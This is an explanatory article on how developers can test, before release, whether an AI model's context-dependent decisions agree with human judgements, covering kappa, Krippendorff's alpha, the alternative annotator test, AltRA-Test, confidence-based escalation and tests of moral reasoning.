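# Checking before release whether an AI model's judgements match human judgements

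## What is being checked, and how agreement is measured

AI models now make or advise on decisions that officials, doctors and content moderators used to make alone, and many of these decisions depend on the details of the individual case. Before releasing a model for such work, its developer may want evidence that it decides as people would. The usual test is to give the same cases to the model and to people, and count how often the model agrees with the people. This count is hard to interpret, and a model can score very well on it but still be useless for the job.

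An AI system might decide whether to excuse missed deadlines on benefits applications. If a claimant applied three weeks late because she was in hospital the whole time, with nobody to write or phone for her, most officials would excuse her, but they would refuse if she only had a cold. If the agency posted the notice to an old address, or a clerk gave her the wrong date, her health hardly matters, because the agency caused the delay. If this is her third late application with the same explanation, an official who excused the first may well refuse this one.

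The claimant is invented, but the considerations come from US Social Security rules on whether a person had "good cause" for being late. No single rule fits her exactly, so the example borrows from several related ones. *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives nine examples of good cause for a late request to review a decision. They include a serious illness that kept the claimant from contacting the agency even through a friend or relative, wrong information from the agency, and a notice that never arrived. The list is open-ended ("include, but are not limited to"), and the ninth example is a catch-all for unusual or unavoidable circumstances, which it does not list. A programmer could try to encode the other eight, though someone would still have to decide which illnesses count as serious. A person who applies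 for a lump-sum death payment more than two years after the death may also have to show good cause, according to J. J. Keller's *Evidence of good cause for exceeding time limits* (2025), a copy of another of these regulations.

A claimant's history can count for or against her. The Social Security Administration's *Good cause for failure to make required reports* states that for a second failure in similar circumstances good cause "normally will not be found". Yet a separate agency instruction accepts a record of earlier on-time reports as evidence when a beneficiary says the latest one was also on time. *Good Cause for Late Filing*, the agency's instructions to administrative law judges, states that a claimant may have good cause because her representative failed to file, but the judge must not infer good cause merely because she has a representative. If that representative keeps filing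 late, the judge considers a referral to the agency's lawyers.

A *context-dependent decision*, like this one, has a right answer that changes with circumstances that no short rule lists in full. *Verification* means checking, before release, whether a model's decisions match a stated *human standard*. That standard is the set of human judgements used for comparison, which may come from one experienced official, a panel, a majority or the full range of opinion. The *developer* builds the model, the *deployer* puts it to use in a particular setting, and the *user* acts on its outputs.

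One real case with all of these parts comes from Nevada's employment agency, which in March 2026 was about to introduce a Google tool that drafts rulings on unemployment-benefit appeals. Google is the developer, the agency is the deployer, and the user is the referee who hears the appeal and must sign off on the ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the agency tested the tool on old appeals, and that the contract required state workers to deem nine in ten of its decisions correct. The tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the appeal documents, but the agency's director said his staff had since fixed these faults. The human standard here is the approval of state workers. This is a weaker comparison than it may seem, because a worker who reads a ruling and approves it has not decided the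 case independently and may be swayed by a plausible draft.

### Matching people and being right

Whether a model matches human judgements is a separate question from whether it is right. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures showing that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. (The figures include procedural errors, so some of those households may not have been eligible.) A model that reproduced every denial would agree with the officials 100% of the time and repeat all of their errors. The same paper describes a "benefits roulette", in which the outcome may depend more on who handles the file than on what is in it. An agency with that problem has no single pattern of decisions for a model to match.

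Disagreement between a model and humans is harder to interpret. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges gave sympathy some weight at the margins. The model therefore failed to match the human standard, but someone who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal would say the judges erred. Posner and Saran lean towards the judges. In a passage quoted by Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a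 rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as law students did, and few people think students would make better judges. In a later experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, the human judges were inconsistent and occasionally got facts or law wrong, so a mismatch with them does not count against the model.

So a mismatch shows that something needs explaining, but someone still has to work out who erred. In the late claimant's case, hospital records show whether she was a patient. But whether two weeks in hospital excuse a three-week delay is a judgement, and without a court ruling there is little to check it against except other people's judgement. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) say that for many tasks in AI evaluation, no ground truth exists and human judgement defines the correct label. Developers measure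 agreement partly because they have no better standard for such tasks.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two judges reach the same verdict. Suppose an experienced official and the model each decide whether to excuse the same 100 late applications. Each excuses 60, and they agree on 80 of the 100, so their raw agreement is 80%.

| | Model excuses | Model refuses | Total |
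|---|---|---|---|
| Official excuses | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Official refuses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.80, but some of it would have arisen by chance. If the official and the model had each picked 60 applications at random to excuse, they would both have excused about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the cases and both refused about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52.

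*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Cohen introduced it in 1960, as Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount in their review of such measures. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58.$$

The numerator is how far above chance the two judges' agreement was, and the denominator is how far above chance it could have been. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

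Whether 0.58 is good depends on conventional cut-offs, which are not derived from the mathematics or from the consequences of a wrong refusal. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applies the widely used bands of Landis and Koch, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common minimum for strong agreement between human annotators, and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

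A single kappa can also hide large differences in agreement between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI models graded chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, and their grades were compared with a human consensus. The overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but those for individual criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A model that decides whether to excuse late claims might likewise agree with humans well on illness and poorly on faulty notices, so a developer should calculate kappa separately for each type of excuse.

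### When exceptions are rare

In the worked example the official excuses most claims. Suppose instead that the official refuses 95 of 100 late claims and excuses five. A model that refuses every claim, whatever the file contains, agrees with the official 95% of the time. Its chance agreement is also 0.95, because it always refuses and the official refuses 95% of the time. Its kappa is therefore 0, which is the right score for a model that exercises no judgement.

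A second model excuses all five deserving claimants and also five undeserving ones. It too agrees with the official on 95 cases in 100, but its kappa is about 0.64. Raw agreement does not show that the first model fails the people for whom the good-cause rule exists. A figure like Nevada's 90% therefore means little unless we know how often the old appeals went each way.

The same thing happens with real data. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compared two automated classifiers that labelled whether a model's written reasoning was faithful. On one batch of 2,829 cases they agreed 80.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42; on another, of 3,232 cases, they agreed slightly more often, 82.3%, and kappa *fell* to 0.35. (Both judges there were machines, but the arithmetic is the same.)

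Kappa can also mislead when exceptions are rare, but in the opposite direction. Suppose a model correctly excuses 90% of deserving claimants and correctly refuses 95% of the rest. On 1,000 cases, half of them deserving, its kappa is 0.85. If only ten of the 1,000 are deserving, its kappa drops to about 0.25, because the model correctly excuses nine claimants but wrongly excuses about 50 of the other 990. The mix of test cases can therefore change kappa greatly even when the model stays the same. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the chance-corrected figures, to separate inconsistent judging from an artefact of lopsided labels.

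*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that kappa measures the wrong quantity for choosing an AI judge. Kappa is symmetric, so it stays the same if the official and the model are swapped in the table, whichever of them is the standard. A lenient model compared with a strict official can therefore get the same score as a strict model compared with a lenient official. The paper proposes averaging the model's success rates on each kind of case instead. In the example, this gives roughly 92% for both mixes and 50% for a model that refuses everyone. This is attractive, but it works only if the official's verdicts are correct. Where that is in doubt, the honest course is probably to publish the whole table (four numbers for a yes-or-no decision) so that readers can compute whichever measure they prefer.

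### Several judges, and stated confidence

Cohen's kappa compares two judges who have both decided every case. Agencies rarely have such complete data, as one official may review forty files and another twelve, with only some in common. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles several judges, missing labels, and ordered ratings such as "weak", "fair" and "strong" excuse. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On the 100 cases in the table it is 0.59, almost the same as kappa. Both measure *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often people agree when they judge the same cases independently, usually with a correction for chance.

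*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are right. This matters to users who need to decide which files to recheck. But a well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell valid claims from invalid ones. If 95% of claims should be refused, a model that refuses every claim with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated but never identifies a valid one. And since "right" usually means "what the official decided", any doubts about the human standard also apply to measurements of calibration.

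### Why human agreement limits what a score can mean

Suppose that seven of ten officials would excuse a claimant for being late and three would refuse. No single verdict on that case can match a randomly chosen official more than 70% of the time. If the officials split this way on every case, the most a model can score against individual officials is 70%, and a score of 90% is reason to suspect a flaw in the test.

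Comparing the model with the majority verdict removes this particular limit, but it leaves the score hard to read. As Omar and colleagues point out, individual annotators also disagree with the majority, so even a human would fall short of a perfect score, and how far short depends on the task. A model's 85% could be better than a typical official manages or much worse. The developer has to measure the officials as well, on the same cases. (Statistical tests exist that turn this comparison into a decision about release.)

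People can disagree a great deal even when they are trained and the stakes are high. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, report on Swiss studies in which four psychiatrists independently judged how much work each disability claimant could still do, one after interviewing the claimant and three after watching the video. The reliability of these judgements was 0.43 in a first study and 0.44 in a second, which had more intensive training. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between claimants, so more than half of the variation came from the psychiatrists and from noise. The paper also describes an earlier exercise in which 23 psychiatrists assessed one hypothetical claimant with depression from identical information. Eight found no impairment,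 ten found partial impairment and four found no capacity for work (the paper accounts for 22 of the 23). If a developer checked a model against only one of these psychiatrists, the result would depend on which one they chose.

A model's score depends on which human judgements it is compared with, even when the model and the cases stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI models that grade medical text, cites a study in which one such model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but the first measure is lenient because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either answer agrees with at least one of them.

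Verification can still be useful when human agreement is low. Omar and colleagues argue that agreement clearly above chance still shows a shared, though noisy, signal, and they recommend testing a model against people only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, the model has little standard to meet, and a developer would do better to find out why the officials disagree.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a developer should do before release. Some think a model is ready for release for a task if it agrees with human judges about as well as they agree with one another. Others want to test the rationale, the reasons stated for a verdict, because a model can match verdicts by imitation and then fail when circumstances change. A third group would test the whole system where it will be used, including its prompts, tools, interface and the official who signs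 off, because the whole system decides the claimant's case. A fourth group thinks no test covers enough situations, so the developer should disclose what it tested, how uncertain the results are and what use it intended, and let deployers and users decide how far to rely on the model.

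## The case for releasing a model that passes an agreement test

An examining board licenses a doctor after assessing her judgement on a finite set of questions and supervised cases, which can't cover every decision she will make. On the first view, a developer can hold a model to the same standard. If the model agrees with qualified people about as well as they agree with one another, on a fair sample of the cases it will decide, the developer has shown as much about it as anyone shows about a new colleague, and may release it for that task.

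*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) similarly likens studies in which models beat doctors at medical reasoning to licensing and board examinations, because both isolate a kind of reasoning that people had thought only experts could do. It concedes that such studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A supporter can reply that board examinations do not reflect it either, and that we still license people on them.

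The argument works best for decisions like the late claimant's, where a verdict can be checked against little except other people's verdicts. If the model does not decide her case, another official will, so it is fair to compare the model with that official, faults included. The Swiss psychiatrists in the previous section are not a very demanding standard, because their ratings reflected more noise than real difference between claimants. A model is also easier to test than a person. A developer can run it on thousands of files overnight and repeat the test next month. Every office that installs the same version gets the model that was tested, whereas one official's good result shows little about other officials.

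That uniformity also means that a model's blind spot affects claimants in every office. If one official has a blind spot about, say, people who care for a sick parent, it affects only her own files, and a claimant elsewhere may get an official without it. "No worse than a typical official" is therefore a weaker assurance for a model than it sounds, because the model's errors may all fall on the same kind of claimant.

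A licence also involves more than an exam. Tarre (2026), in *Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity*, reports the view of Andrew Rochford, an Australian doctor who has proposed a method for comparing AI decisions with professional ones. He says that we trust surgeons because of their training, registration and accountability, and because we can withdraw that trust. Someone who favours agreement tests can accept all this and still want the exam first, but they then need to set a pass mark.

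### Why a fixed pass mark does not work

The simplest pass mark is a number chosen in advance. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that first checks whether experts apply a written standard consistently, then whether an automated judge reproduces their agreed labels on cases held back for testing. The target is an F1 score above 0.70. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For late claims, precision is the share of claims excused by the model that the official also excused, and recall is the share of claims excused by the official that the model also excused.

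Checking the experts first is sensible, since a model cannot reproduce a standard that the experts themselves apply inconsistently. But the 0.70 threshold is a convention, and it is sometimes very easy to meet. In the earlier example, the official excused 60 of 100 claims. A model that excused every claim, regardless of what was in the file, would have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1 on excusals. Its F1 would be 0.75, so it would pass.

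Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that no universal standard exists for setting such thresholds, and that the right one may differ between datasets. They propose comparing the model with the annotators, the people who label the cases. A model passes if it represents the rest of the group about as well as one of the group's own members does. They designed the test for researchers who want a model to label data in place of hired people. Using it to decide on a release is a fairly natural extension, because an official who decides a file is in effect labelling it "excuse" or "refuse".

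### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Suppose officials A, B and C independently decide the same 100 late applications, and the model decides them too.

The test first leaves out A and treats B and C as the standard. On each file, the model and A each get a score equal to the share of B and C whose verdict they match, which is 0, ½ or 1. The model and A tie when they reach the same verdict or when B and C disagree, so most files are ties. Say they tie on 80 files, the model does better on 8 and A does better on 12.

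The next step turns these counts into two *advantage probabilities*, with ties counting for both. The model did at least as well as A on 88 files, so its probability is 0.88. A did at least as well as the model on 92, so hers is 0.92, which is 0.04 higher than the model's.

A deficit does not sink the model, because it is cheaper than A. The test allows for this with a margin, written ε, and checks whether the data rule out a deficit as large as ε. This makes it a *non-inferiority test*: a statistical test that the model is not worse than a human judge by more than a margin fixed in advance. Calderon and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2 when the annotators are experts. The calculation is a paired t-test on the per-file differences, which are 1 where A did better, −1 where the model did better and 0 for a tie. Their mean is 0.04 and their standard deviation about 0.448, so

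$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.04 - 0.20}{0.448/\sqrt{100}} \approx -3.6.$$

If the model's true deficit were 0.20, a result this favourable would occur about three times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0003). The model therefore "wins" against A, meaning only that it is probably not much worse than A.

The test then leaves out B, and then C, and repeats the whole comparison. Three tests give the model three chances of a lucky win, and the tests overlap, since each official's verdicts help to form the standard for the other two. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% even when tests depend on one another. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own bar. The model wins every comparison up to the last p-value that falls below its bar. With invented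 p-values for B and C:

| Official left out | p-value | Bar after correction | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| B | 0.04 | 0.018 | No |
| C | 0.20 | 0.027 | No |

Finally, the test computes the *winning rate*, the share of officials against whom the model wins, and passes the model if the rate is at least 0.5. Here the model wins against one of the three officials, so it fails. Without the correction, the 0.04 would have counted as a win and the model would have passed with two out of three.

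The test needs at least three annotators, and Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. They ran it on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, using ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The models are old, so their pass rates are a poor guide to how current ones would do, but the differences between criteria within a task are still informative. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether the border was irregular. When judging replies meant to support queer teenagers, every model passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but on four of the other nine criteria, no model passed.

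Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each setting separately and correcting across all the comparisons. For late claims, five kinds of excuse and three officials would make 15 comparisons. The developer would then report, for example, that the model passed on three of the five kinds. Each kind needs its own files, so the work grows quickly. Calderon and colleagues call testing hundreds of settings an open challenge and suggest sampling representative ones.

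### How the margin decides the result

The test replaces an arbitrary pass mark with an arbitrary margin, ε. This is an improvement, because a developer has to justify how much worse than a person the model may be. But the result depends heavily on the margin chosen. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε on their own data, every model failed on all but one dataset below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3. In the worked example, the model wins easily against A at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.1 the p-value rises to about 0.09 and it does not win.

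Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the margin, ε, at 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The margin is most lenient for experts because replacing them saves the most money, even though they are also the most reliable standard. That is reasonable for a researcher, for whom a few more wrong labels mean a noisier study. When an agency uses a model to decide claims, however, the agency keeps the savings while claimants bear the errors. A developer using the test for release should probably base ε on the harm a wrong refusal would do. The method allows this, since Calderon and colleagues include the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing ε. They also suggest that high-stakes fields could require a winning rate above 0.5.

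The direction of the margin is also easy to get wrong. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, uses the test on 45 solutions to check a model that grades answers. It describes ε = 0.20 as the "stricter" penalty for cases where the reference grader is an expert, but a larger ε makes the test easier to pass.

A developer could also get a poor model through the test by comparing it with poor human judges. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this possible misuse and say their procedure cannot fully prevent it. They recommend that developers report who the annotators were and how well they agreed, publish the annotators' labels, and, if agreement was low, use a small margin and more cases.

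Rare exceptions cause a more serious problem for good-cause decisions. Suppose all three officials agree on all 100 files, refusing 95 and excusing five. A model that refuses everyone ties with each official on 95 files and loses on five, a deficit of only 0.05. It wins against all three officials at ε = 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, so its winning rate is 1 even though it refuses every claimant who deserved to be excused.

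Something close to this happened in Calderon and colleagues' experiments. People rating whether summaries were consistent with their source gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model whose ratings on that dataset barely correlated with people's (0.12), passed the test for consistency because it also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues see some merit in the result, since the model did match how people rated. They also propose a version of the test that gives more weight to cases with rare labels, which a developer checking exceptions to a rule would need.

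### AltRA-Test: replacing one person on a panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to judge all the cases, which agencies can rarely arrange. Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the older test, designed AltRA-Test to remove this requirement. It needs at least three human verdicts on each file but does not need to know who gave them. It works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of files at random from the test set, putting each back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the set.
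2. For each file drawn, pick three of its human verdicts. Together these form an all-human panel.
3. Copy the panel, and on each file replace one verdict, chosen at random, with the model's.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for both panels and subtract the human figure from the mixed one. Add a margin to this gap.
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The model passes if the gap plus the margin is above zero in about 95% of the repetitions.

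Repeated resampling of this kind, known as a *bootstrap*, shows how much the result might have changed with a different set of files. The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1 - R_h).$$

Here $R_h$ is the human panel's alpha and $k$ is the number of judges on the panel. The constant $c$ is the largest proportional rise in disagreement that the developer will accept on a panel of $k_c$ judges. Omar and colleagues recommend $c = 0.1$ with $k_c = 3$.

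If three officials have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.40 = 0.04. Swapping in the model is therefore allowed to lower the panel's alpha to 0.56 at most. If the officials had an alpha of 0.90, the margin would be only 0.01. With a panel of six, the factor $k_c/k$ halves the margin, because one judge in six has about half as much influence on the total as one in three.

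The model itself may fall short by more than the panel's loss of 0.04. A panel of three has three pairs of judges, two of which include the model. If the model excuses claims at about the same rate as the officials, the panel's alpha is roughly the average agreement across the three pairs. If that average is 0.56 and the two remaining officials agree at 0.60, the model's agreement with each of them must be about 0.54. The test therefore tolerates a loss of about 0.06 in each pair that includes the model, which still seems modest.

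AltRA-Test also deals better with the model that refuses everyone. When three officials agree perfectly, $1 - R_h$ is zero and so is the margin. If that model replaces one of them, each of the five deserving files gets two "excuse" verdicts and one "refuse". Alpha then falls from 1 to about 0.48, so the model fails.

### What happened when researchers ran it

Omar and colleagues first ran AltRA-Test on simulated judges, where they knew the right answers and could make the model more or less accurate than the people. With 100 cases, 88% of the better models passed, and with 200 cases, 98% did. Fewer than 5% of the worse models passed. At any given rate of false passes, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models than the older test did.

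They then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every medium, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. The models passed in 71 pairs (35%) with the default prompt and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. In 49 of the 71 default passes, the panel's members agreed with one another more when the model was one of them.

Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including one on hate speech and one on persuasion. High human agreement did not guarantee a pass: on a dataset about loneliness, people agreed at 0.90, but the best model lowered the panel's agreement to 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed most often, but on only 16 of the 20 datasets, even with a choice of prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, as did Gemma-3-12B,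 a far smaller open model. A model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether it will pass on a particular task, and Omar and colleagues conclude that researchers should test each task separately.

One of the datasets, Scruples, is closer to the late claimant's case than restaurant reviews are. It contains people's moral judgements of real-life anecdotes, and those judgements depend on the details of each story. The human panel's alpha was 0.38. It rose to 0.45 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel and fell to 0.08 with the small Llama-3.2-3B. So at least one current model can join a panel on a context-dependent moral task without making it less consistent, although the people on this panel did not agree much.

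Passing the test seems to track accuracy on questions that have a right answer. The image dataset CIFAR-10H has known correct labels, and people got 94% of them right. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence about the test's statistics, but naming the object in a small picture is a very different task from judging how good an excuse is.

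The test needs encouragingly few cases. Among models that passed with 300 cases, the median number needed was 111. At three verdicts each, that is about 330 human decisions, which a benefits agency could collect in a few weeks. Good-cause decisions have only two labels, however, and Omar and colleagues say such tasks need more cases. The median also applies only to models good enough to pass, and a hundred files may contain too few exceptions to put a tight bound on the model's error rate for them.

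Omar and colleagues also state limits that more data would not remove. A test that relies on human verdicts cannot detect errors that the model and the humans share. If officials wrongly refuse claimants whose notices went to an old address, a model that does the same raises the panel's alpha. The test does not examine reasons either, so a model that reaches the officials' verdicts on different grounds passes too. A model can also pass against the whole pool of annotators while failing against one group within it.

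A pass also means little where people barely agree. A judge who answers at random agrees with others only at the level of chance, so giving it one of the three seats on a panel removes about two-thirds of the panel's alpha. If the officials' alpha is 0.60, the loss is 0.40, well over the margin of 0.04, and the random judge fails. If their alpha is 0.05, the loss is only about 0.03 and the margin grows to 0.095, so the random judge passes. In the simulations, random models began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend a floor of 0.2 for human alpha.

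### Models that answer only when confident

Both of these tests pass or fail a model on all the cases together. A developer could instead release the model only for the cases it handles well, much as a new official decides routine cases and refers the rest to a supervisor. Jung, Brahman and Choi developed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* (2024).

Their models judged which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. To measure a model's confidence, the researchers prompted it to imitate several annotators, each with its own set of example judgements, and took the share of these simulated annotators that agreed. The user picks a target, such as 80% agreement with people. The method then uses cases with human labels to look for a confidence threshold above which the model meets the target, even after allowing for sampling error. The model judges only the cases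 where its confidence is above that threshold. The rest go to a stronger and more expensive model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

Jung and colleagues tried this on part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes on which chatbot answer is better. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement when it had to judge every case. The selective method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases, even though it used much cheaper models, such as Mistral-7B, for some of the work.

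If results like these carried over to 1,000 late claims, the models would decide about 800 and officials about 200. This split is attractive because officials would spend their time on the claims where the models are unsure. But with 80% agreement, as many as 160 of the models' 800 verdicts could differ from an official's, which is too many for benefits decisions. A stricter target would leave more claims to the officials.

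The guarantee is also an average over the cases that the models answer, so a model can meet it while getting the exceptions wrong. Suppose 40 of the 800 claimants deserve to be excused and the model confidently refuses all 800. It agrees with the officials on 95% of them, which exceeds the target, yet none of the 40 reaches a human. A developer would need a separate guarantee for the claims that officials would excuse. That requires enough such claims in the labelled set, but they are scarce.

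### Blind comparison with professionals

All these methods need human verdicts that the model has not influenced. Nevada's check on old appeals did not meet this condition, because staff read the model's rulings before approving them. Having professionals decide the same cases without seeing the model's rulings would fix this.

Rochford's 2026 proposal, Above-the-Loop Governance, is based on this idea. By Tarre's account, an organisation would draw a statistical sample of an AI system's decisions and have qualified professionals judge the same cases blind. It would then compute an agreement score for each class of decision and keep the cases, the judgements and any action taken as an audit record. If the system repeatedly diverged from the professionals on one class, people would take over those decisions while someone looked for the cause. The organisation would treat disagreement among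 the professionals as a sign that its criteria are unclear or that the decision is unsuitable for automation.

Rochford compares this with medicine, where researchers test a treatment on a proper sample of patients, and doctors keep monitoring it for as long as they prescribe it. Academics at the University of Sydney reviewed the paper, including its statistics, but Tarre reports no trial of the method. The method is also designed for systems already in use. A developer could adapt it for use before release by running the model on incoming files without acting on its verdicts, while officials decide the same files as usual. If three officials decided each sampled file, the developer could run AltRA-Test on the results.

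In medicine, researchers have already tried the central element, a blinded comparison on the same cases. In a 2026 study in *Science*, an OpenAI model and physicians diagnosed 76 real emergency patients from their records. The model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases, against 55% for the physicians. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praises the study but points out that the task was to give a blinded second opinion on diagnosis. Nobody was managing a patient or deciding in real time. On the licensing view, such a result would support releasing the model to give second opinions, but a developer who wanted it to run an emergency room would have to test that separately.

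The human side of the comparison needs as much care as the model's. Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 published cases, against 20% for 21 experienced physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the study restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and colleagues, both of which they would have at work. The test conditions made qualified people weak judges, which a check of their qualifications would not reveal. Officials who judge late claims for a release test should therefore have the resources they normally use, including the manual, the claimant's earlier file and a colleague to ask. If they normally telephone the hospital when a record is unclear, they should be able to do that too.

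## The case for testing reasons as well as verdicts

People who want to test reasons as well as verdicts worry that a model which agrees with officials for the wrong reasons may disagree with them once the facts change.

Suppose a claimant applied late because he was in jail for theft. An official refuses to excuse him because he could have written from his cell. A model also refuses, but because theft is wrong, and an agreement test counts the two verdicts as a match. The next claimant was also in jail for theft, but the jail held back his post for a month. The official excuses him, while the model refuses again for the same reason as before. Unless the test set includes a case like the second, the developer can collect any number of matching verdicts without noticing that the model's reasons differ from the official's.

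This model lacks *moral competence*, which means producing acceptable judgements because of the considerations that matter rather than by imitation. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare this with mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would say it understood arithmetic.

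A supporter of agreement tests can reply that the model's reasons don't matter if future files resemble the tested ones. If one file in a thousand involves a jail that holds back post, the model gets one file in a thousand wrong. This is a fair reply while the files stay the same, but agencies change their letters and rules. An official who refuses for the right reason can adjust to the change, but the developer has no grounds to expect that the model will.

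### Three problems for tests of moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argue that existing tests do not establish moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes their proposals in an article about co-author Joshua May, a philosopher.

A model was probably trained on the standard moral test questions and what people have written about them, so it can imitate a good answer without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call for adversarial questions that no model has seen, written so that a model which guesses what the questioner wants to hear will get them wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. An adversarial test for late claims could use a more ordinary case. A claimant might say truthfully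 that she was in hospital every day for three weeks, because she works there as a nurse. A model that responds to the word "hospital" would excuse her. Haas and colleagues would also put the same question in several wordings and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question.

Another problem is that many considerations can bear on one decision. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. So Haas and colleagues want test questions with details that can be changed, some morally relevant and some not, to see whether the model can tell which details matter.

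They also raise the problem of pluralism, which is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. According to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve this, and the paper suggests a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. The problem is milder for late claims because regulations settle part of the standard, but officials can still differ.

May doubts that current systems have moral competence, but the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has yet tested for it properly. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Verdicts* from a survey of 69 papers. Most of the studies used scenarios in which the morally relevant facts were already pointed out, and researchers put more weight on accurate verdicts than on good reasoning.

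### Matching verdicts on different grounds

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) checked whether models that agree with people also give the same reasons. They chose 500 short cases, 100 from each of the five parts of ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and so did seven models. In three of the parts, the judges also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

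The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases, but their reasons matched less well. In the part on everyday morality, a judge who called an act wrong could tick any of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both ticked by the number either ticked. If one judge ticks harm and disrespect and another ticks harm and dishonesty, their overlap is one third. The average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model.

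That gap is small, and Machidon and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They also pool the three strongest models with four smaller ones in the 0.35, so it is hard to say how far the best models differ from people. The principles people stated overlapped with one another's by less than half, so models had no single set of human reasons to match. At most, the two figures show that a model's stated principles resemble a person's slightly less than another person's would.

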